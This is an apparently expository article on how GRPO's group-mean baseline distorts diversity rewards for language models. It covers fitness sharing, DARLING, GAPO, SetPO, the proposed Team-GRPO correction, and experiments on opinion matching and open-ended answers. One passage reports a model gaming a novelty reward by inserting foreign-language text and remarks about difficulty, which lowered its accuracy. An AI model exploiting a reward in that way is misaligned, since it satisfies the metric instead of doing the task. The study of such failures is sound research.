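A developer can try to keep a policy from narrowing by rewarding responses that differ from the others in their group, as EVOL-RL's novelty reward does. But subtracting the group's mean is harmless only if each reward depends on a single response. When responses are rewarded for being different, each one also affects the rewards of the others, and therefore the mean that the algorithm subtracts from its own reward. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) show in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that this changes what training maximizes. In groups of two, it can cancel the reward for diversity completely.

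### Fitness sharing in genetic algorithms

Genetic algorithms have used rewards of this kind for decades. Fitness sharing lowers a candidate's fitness if the population contains others like it. Sareni and Krähenbühl (1998), in *Fitness Sharing and Niching Methods Revisited*, credit the idea to Holland and an improved version, published in 1987, to Goldberg and Richardson. Horn (1997), in *The Nature of Niching*, traces fitness sharing to the observation that, in nature, a limited resource can support only a limited number of the organisms that share it. In a genetic algorithm, each peak of the fitness function is such a resource, or niche.

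The usual formula divides a candidate's fitness $f_i$ by a niche count, which measures how crowded its surroundings are:

$$f_i'=\frac{f_i}{\sum_j \operatorname{sh}(d_{ij})},\qquad \operatorname{sh}(d)=\max\!\Big(0,\,1-\frac dR\Big).$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between candidates $i$ and $j$, and $R$ is the niche radius, beyond which two candidates don't affect each other. The sum includes the candidate itself, so a candidate with no others within $R$ keeps its full fitness.

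Suppose a population of 90 occupies two distant peaks with heights of 1 and ½. With 45 identical candidates on each peak, the shared fitness is 1/45 on the higher peak and 1/90 on the lower one. The higher peak therefore gains candidates until it has 60 and the lower one has 30, when the shared fitness is 1/60 on both. Without sharing, proportionate selection would move the whole population to the higher peak.

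Sareni and Krähenbühl consider the choice of $R$ the method's main flaw, because choosing it requires knowing how far apart the peaks are. Sharing also doesn't remove the noise of selection. In their tests on functions with five peaks, stochastic universal sampling kept the population closest to the ideal proportions. Tournament selection produced unstable groups and lost peaks in short runs with 30 candidates.

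Other niching methods include crowding, in which a new candidate replaces a similar one, and clearing, in which only the best candidates in each niche keep their fitness.

### Diversity rewards for language models

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DARLING, which multiplies a response's quality score by the share of the other responses in its group that differ from it in meaning. DARLING uses a trained classifier to determine whether two responses are equivalent. If two of four jokes about programming use the same pun on "bug", each of those two differs from two of the other three jokes and keeps ⅔ of its score. The remaining two jokes keep their full scores.

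Experiments with DARLING used two Llama models, 10,000 user prompts and groups of eight responses. They measured diversity with NoveltyBench, which counts the distinct answers a model gives to the same prompt. Ordinary GRPO reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's count from 5.28 to 2.08, while DARLING raised it to 5.49. The 70-billion-parameter model's count went from 2.95 to 2.31 with GRPO and to 4.26 with DARLING. DARLING also had a higher win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general quality, with 55.2% to GRPO's 48.7% on the smaller model.

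DARLING subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. When Li and colleagues added the division back, the smaller model's count fell from 5.49 to 3.35. They attribute the drop to noise in groups whose rewards are nearly tied.

Several other methods reward differences within the group:

- GAPO, which Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, rewards answers that are rare in the group, so that the policy learns to choose evenly among valid ones.
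- *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) rewards stories whose genre, style or tone is rare in the group.
- Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, reward a response for being far from the average meaning of a subgroup. Their role-playing models produced about 30% more clusters of distinct responses than models trained with GRPO.

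The measure of difference needs to be chosen carefully because the policy can exploit it. When Li and colleagues rewarded unusual four-word sequences in solutions to mathematics problems, the model inserted text in other languages and remarks about how hard the problem was. Its accuracy fell below that of a model trained with GRPO and no diversity reward. The short-story method measures differences in genre and style instead of wording, partly to avoid this problem.

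All of these methods use the combined reward to compute a group-relative advantage. Anschel and colleagues argue that this leaves the gradient unbiased, because the reward formula doesn't contain the policy's parameters. According to Gao and colleagues, the argument doesn't account for the effect of each response on the rewards of the others in its group.

### What the group baseline does to these rewards

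Let $r_k$ be the reward of response $k$. It may depend on the whole group, as long as it treats the groupmates alike. The objective $J$ is the expected average reward of the group. What a response $y$ contributes has two parts:

$$v(y)=\mathbb E[r_1\mid y_1=y],\qquad e(y)=\sum_{j=2}^{G}\mathbb E[r_j\mid y_1=y].$$

The value $v(y)$ of a response $y$ is its own expected reward. Its effect on the others, $e(y)$, is the expected total reward of the other responses in the group when $y$ is included. For an ordinary reward, which doesn't depend on the rest of the group, $e(y)$ is the same for every response and drops out of the gradient.

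With $s(y)$ for the gradient of the log-probability, the derivation takes three steps:

1. A change in the policy affects every response in the group, so the gradient of $J$ multiplies $s(y_k)$ by the sum of all the rewards. On average, this gives $\nabla J=\mathbb E[(v+e)\,s]$.
2. Without a group baseline, the algorithm multiplies $s(y_k)$ by $r_k$ alone. The average direction is $\mathbb E[v\,s]$, which leaves out the effect on the others.
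3. RLOO subtracts the groupmates' average reward. Given $y_k$, this average has the expected value $e(y_k)/(G-1)$, so the average direction is

$$\mathbb E\Big[\Big(v-\frac{e}{G-1}\Big)s\Big].$$

GRPO without the standard deviation differs from RLOO only in scale, so its gradient has the same direction. A response's effect on the rewards of the other responses in its group thus has a weight of +1 in the true gradient, 0 in training without a group baseline, and $-1/(G-1)$ in GRPO, so under GRPO a response gets less credit if it raises the others' rewards.

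To see what this does to a diversity bonus, take the reward

$$r_k=f(y_k)+\frac{\lambda}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne k}d(y_k,y_j),$$

where $f$ is quality, $d$ is the distance between two responses and $\lambda$ is the weight of the bonus. Let $D(y)$ be the average distance from $y$ to a fresh sample from the policy. The response's own bonus is $\lambda D(y)$ on average. Its distance from each groupmate also makes up a share $1/(G-1)$ of that groupmate's bonus. Over all $G-1$ groupmates, this adds up to another $\lambda D(y)$.

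The true gradient therefore counts the bonus twice, as $2\lambda D$, and training without a group baseline counts it once. GRPO counts it $1-1/(G-1)$ times, so the share it keeps is

$$\frac{G-2}{2(G-1)}.$$

| Group size | Weight on the effect on others | Share of the bonus that GRPO keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | −⅓ | ⅓ |
| 8 | −1/7 | 3/7 |
| Very large | 0 | ½ |

Whether the missing half is a loss depends on what the developer wants. If each response should get credit only for its own bonus, with its groupmates held fixed, the right comparison is with $\lambda D$, and GRPO keeps 6/7 of the bonus in groups of eight and 98% in groups of 64. Gao and colleagues answer that developers judge most of these methods by a property of the whole set, such as its coverage, which requires a weight of +1. They add that no developer would intend a negative weight, and in groups of two GRPO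 loses the whole bonus by either standard.

### Two good responses

Now suppose the reward is quality times a factor for diversity, $q(1+\lambda d)$, with $\lambda=2$. The policy generates two responses to a prompt, both with a quality of 0.8. If they are completely different, $d=1$ and each earns 2.4. If they are the same, $d=0$ and each earns 0.8. The two rewards are equal in both cases, so both advantages are zero, and the policy doesn't learn that the diverse pair earned more.

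If the qualities $q_1$ and $q_2$ differ, the advantage of the first response is

$$\tfrac12\,(q_1-q_2)(1+\lambda d).$$

Distance between two responses only increases the reward for the better one and the penalty for the worse one. With qualities of 0.8 and 0.6, the better response gets +0.1 if the two are the same and +0.3 if they are completely different. The worse response's penalty also triples. A larger $\lambda$ increases it further, so raising the weight on diversity to stop a collapse would speed up the collapse.

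### Spite in small populations

Gao and colleagues describe GRPO as a tournament in which each response's payoff is its reward minus the average reward of its groupmates. These payoffs always sum to zero. A response can raise its payoff by getting a higher reward or by lowering the rewards of the others.

The same incentive appears in evolutionary theory. An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that no rare alternative can displace once most of the population uses it. *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) extended the concept from infinite to finite populations. Schaffer found that stable behaviour there is "spiteful", meaning that it raises the player's own payoff and lowers those of its competitors. The effect is stronger in smaller populations.

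A small example shows why size matters. An action costs a player 1 point and takes a total of 3 points from the other members of a population of $n$. Relative to their average, the player's payoff changes by

$$-1+\frac{3}{n-1}.$$

The action's relative payoff is +2 in a population of two, 0 in a population of four and −0.57 in a population of eight. Selection on relative payoff would therefore favour the action only in populations smaller than four, even though the action leaves everyone with less. If we treat a GRPO group as the population, the factor $1/(n-1)$ in the relative payoff is the weight that GRPO puts on a response's effect on the other responses.

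A response that copies another in its group loses its diversity bonus, but the other response loses the same amount. In groups of two, these losses cancel exactly when rewards are measured relative to the group, so copying carries no penalty.

### A test with four options

Gao and colleagues first tested their predictions on a task where they could read the policy's probabilities directly. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, to choose one of four options with qualities of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. A response's bonus was the share of groupmates that chose a different option, and $\lambda$ was set to 1.

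The theory predicts where training should stop. If option $y$ has the probability $\pi(y)$, its average distance from a fresh sample is $1-\pi(y)$. At rest, every option that the policy still uses must earn the same credit, so

$$f(y)-c\,\pi(y)$$

must be equal for all of them, where $c$ is the number of times the estimator counts the bonus. For the true gradient, $c=2$, and the solution is 0.5375, 0.2875, 0.1375 and 0.0375. For GRPO in groups of four, $c=\tfrac23$, and the policy should keep only the two best options, with probabilities of 0.875 and 0.125. The table shows the policies after 500 training steps. Team-GRPO is the corrected method of Gao and colleagues, which follows the true gradient.

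| Method | Group size | Best option | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GRPO | 4 | 0.878 | 0.122 | 0 | 0 |
| GRPO | 8 | 0.797 | 0.203 | 0 | 0 |
| No group baseline | 2 | 0.758 | 0.242 | 0 | 0 |
| Team-GRPO | 2 | 0.541 | 0.285 | 0.136 | 0.038 |

In all 12 runs for which the theory gives an exact formula, the differences between the predicted and trained probabilities added up to at most 0.018. GRPO in groups of two chose the best option every time even with $\lambda=5$. The policies were almost the same on prompts the model hadn't seen.

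Dividing by the standard deviation changed GRPO's result but didn't correct it. The best option ended with a probability of 0.695 in groups of four and 0.717 in groups of eight, still well above 0.54. The division can't help in groups of two, because the shared bonus has already cancelled out.

### Matching the spread of human opinion

Some applications need a policy to reproduce a distribution, such as a country's answers to a survey. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could usually describe such a distribution but not sample from it. When told to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, the model gave heads a probability of 67.8%.

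A score for how well the whole group matches the target doesn't help, because it gives every response the same reward. Arabi and colleagues instead give each response the reward

$$2\big(t(y)-\hat p(y)\big),$$

where $t(y)$ is the target probability of its answer and $\hat p(y)$ is the share of its groupmates that gave the same answer. Training with this reward lowered the probability of heads to 4.1%. They prove that subtracting the group mean adds a push of size $1/G$ toward fewer answers. In their groups of 64 it moves the best policy by at most 0.016 in total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability.

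Gao and colleagues ran a similar test on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with answers from people in many countries. The model had to answer as a randomly selected adult from a given country. The reward was $2t(y)-\hat p(y)$, which subtracts $\hat p(y)$ once instead of twice. Its average over the group measures how closely the policy matches the target, so it is the right objective if the algorithm follows the true gradient.

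In groups of two, GRPO cancels the penalty for repetition and leaves only $2t(y)$. The policy then maximizes its reward by always giving the most common answer. The table shows the squared error on 510 new questions after 200 steps, with 256 responses per step at every group size. The untrained model's error was 0.197.

| Method | Groups of 2 | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
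| GRPO, divided by the standard deviation | 0.508 | 0.207 | Not reported |
| No group baseline | 0.131 | Same average update | Same average update |
| Arabi and colleagues' reward, mean-centred | Same as GRPO | 0.096 | 0.073 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

With groups of two, GRPO made the model two and a half times worse than before training. On 97% of the test items, the model gave the same answer in at least nine in ten samples. Removing the group baseline would have prevented most of the decline.

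Larger groups prevented the collapse, but GRPO's error stayed close to the untrained model's. When the target shares for four opinions are 45%, 30%, 15% and 10%, the formula for where GRPO settles gives 72.5%, 27.5%, 0% and 0% with groups of four. Groups of eight improve this only to 67.5%, 32.5%, 0% and 0%, so the two least common opinions still disappear.

A simpler remedy may work at larger group sizes. Arabi and colleagues' reward is the same as the one used for GRPO except that it doubles the penalty for repetition, and this change was enough to match Team-GRPO in groups of eight.

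### Open-ended answers

For a test closer to ordinary use, Gao and colleagues trained the same 9-billion-parameter model on 4,000 user prompts. The reward was $q(1+2D)$, where $q$ was a reward model's score for the response and $D$ was the average distance between the response's embedding (a vector representing its meaning) and those of the other responses in its group. They then generated ten responses to each of 400 NoveltyBench prompts. Utility is the sum of the quality of the responses that differ from earlier ones, with less weight on later responses. The table gives averages over three training runs.

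| Model | Distinct answers | Utility | Quality of the first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.33 | 4.01 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 2.65 | 3.44 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of 2 | 4.56 | 4.61 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 3.51 | 4.12 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of 8 | 4.55 | 4.68 | 8.70 |

GRPO in groups of two reduced diversity despite the large bonus for it. When asked for a random prime number between 1 and 50, the model trained with GRPO chose 23 in seven of ten responses, while the Team-GRPO model named six different primes. Giving diversity more weight in GRPO made the responses less diverse, as the formula for two responses predicts. When $\lambda$ rose from 0.25 to 2, the average distance between responses late in training fell from 0.193 to 0.147.

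GRPO also moved further from the original model than Team-GRPO did, which could by itself reduce diversity. But when Gao and colleagues compared checkpoints at equal KL divergence, Team-GRPO still produced 1.12 more distinct answers and scored 0.84 points higher on utility in groups of two. Team-GRPO also had more distinct answers and higher utility at both group sizes with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as an outside judge.

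Team-GRPO's responses were more diverse, but its first response scored 0.53 points lower than GRPO's in groups of two and 0.37 lower in groups of eight. The reward encourages this trade-off, but a user who reads only one answer would be better off with the model trained by GRPO. Several good answers are more useful for brainstorming, or when another program can choose among them.

The comparison in groups of eight may exaggerate GRPO's disadvantage, because Gao and colleagues varied $\lambda$ only in groups of two. Li and colleagues also used mean-centring in groups of eight, and their smaller model gave slightly more distinct answers after training than before. Their classifier treats two responses as either the same or different, whereas embedding distances vary continuously. In exact calculations on small examples, GRPO in groups of eight reached 93% of the best possible group reward with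 same-or-different distances and 70% with continuous ones. The two studies also used different base models and reward formulas, so the type of distance can explain only part of the contrast.

### Crediting a response for what it adds

Team-GRPO compares the group's total reward with the total it would have without the response. If $R(S)$ is the total reward of a set of responses $S$, computed as if $S$ were the whole group $\mathcal G$, the advantage is

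$$A_k=R(\mathcal G)-\frac{G}{G-1}\,R(\mathcal G\setminus\{y_k\}).$$

This equals $G$ times the change in the group's average reward from adding $y_k$. The subtracted term doesn't depend on $y_k$, so it is a valid baseline.

If three of four equally good responses are identical and one is different, a simple distance term with $\lambda=1$ gives the different response a bonus of 1 and the others ⅓ each. GRPO subtracts the mean of ½, which leaves an advantage of +0.5 for the different one and −0.17 for each of the others.

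The group's total bonus is 2. Without the different response it would be 0, so Team-GRPO gives that response +2. Without one of the identical responses the total would still be 2, so each of these gets $2-\tfrac43\times2=-0.67$. RLOO would give +0.67 and −0.22 instead. Both methods put quality on the same scale, so Team-GRPO gives the diversity bonus three times as much weight relative to quality as RLOO does.

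For rewards built from distances between pairs of responses, the correction reuses distances already computed, so it needs no extra model calls. A judge that scores the whole set would have to make $G$ extra evaluations per group. In groups of two, removing one response leaves nothing to compare, so Gao and colleagues estimate the missing total from the remaining response and the rest of the batch. In an exact calculation with groups of four or more, the corrected updates had 1.1 to 2.1 times the variance of RLOO's. Averaging over more prompts reduces this noise, but it can't remove GRPO's bias.

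*SetPO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had already used the same kind of credit for mathematics. It measures how much the group's diversity falls when one response is removed and adds this amount to the advantage after normalizing the verifier's rewards, so the group mean can't cancel it. With a 7-billion-parameter model, adding SetPO raised average first-attempt accuracy on six benchmarks from 47.2% to 52.8% for GRPO and from 51.7% to 53.8% for DAPO. These comparisons show that adding a diversity reward helps, but they don't isolate the benefit of computing its credit correctly.

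### When a larger bonus is enough

If the bonus is symmetric, meaning that a pair of responses adds the same amount to both rewards, a developer can keep GRPO and multiply the bonus by

$$\frac{2(G-1)}{G-2}.$$

The factor is 3 in groups of four and 7/3 in groups of eight. In the test with four options, GRPO in groups of four with $\lambda=3$ ended at probabilities of 0.538, 0.286, 0.130 and 0.046, almost the same policy as Team-GRPO with $\lambda=1$. No factor works in groups of two, because GRPO keeps none of the bonus there.

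The factor doesn't work in general when the reward multiplies quality by distance. A good response then gains more from being different than a poor one does, so part of the reward only shifts credit between the two. GRPO amplifies this part, even though it has no effect on the group's total. In exact calculations with graded quality and continuous distances, the best choice of $\lambda$ gave GRPO 11% of the optimal group reward in groups of two, 89% in groups of four and 96% in groups of eight. Tuning recovers most of the loss in larger groups, but it requires a search for the right value.

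A developer could also add the two rewards instead of multiplying them. When Li and colleagues standardized quality and diversity separately and added them, their model gave fewer distinct answers (5.23 versus 5.49 with multiplication) and won fewer comparisons (53.2% versus 55.2%). The additive version would be easier to correct because its diversity term is symmetric.

### Rewards on which GRPO loses little or nothing

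The damage depends on how a reward divides credit within the group. Gao and colleagues calculated where GRPO would converge under several rewards. The table gives the group reward at each of those points as a percentage of Team-GRPO's.

| Reward | Groups of 2 | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a target distribution | −31% | 67% | 75% |
| Correctness times the number of strategies | 67% | 53% | 44% |
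| Credit only for valid answers that no groupmate gave | 3% | 94% | 40% |
| One unit of credit per distinct answer, split among the responses that give it | 61% | 100% | 100% |
| One unit of credit per group, split among the correct responses | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Dividing by the standard deviation changed GRPO's results by at most nine percentage points, and GRPO still scored below Team-GRPO wherever it had done so before. However, the group mean does not cause every shortfall. When answers earned credit only if no other group member gave them, training without a group baseline also reached only 40% in groups of eight.

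In the bottom row, the group's total reward is 1 if any response is correct, so its average over many groups is pass@k with $k=G$. GRPO loses none of this reward because a policy that always answers correctly maximizes it and is also an equilibrium of the tournament. But the calculation covers a single prompt, so it leaves out how pass@k falls when a policy narrows to one strategy for every problem.

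Credit for pass@k provides no training signal if every response in the group receives the full unit instead of a share, because all rewards within each group are then equal. Win rates within a group have a fixed sum, so GRPO instead amplifies them slightly, by a factor of $G/(G-1)$, which is harmless when they are the only reward.

Splitting credit among responses that give the same answer is fitness sharing with sharply separated niches of equal value. In a group of two, different answers earn 1 each and identical answers earn ½ each, so GRPO again does not distinguish between the two pairs. In groups of four or eight, rarer answers earn more, and in this calculation that was enough for GRPO to reach the best possible spread.
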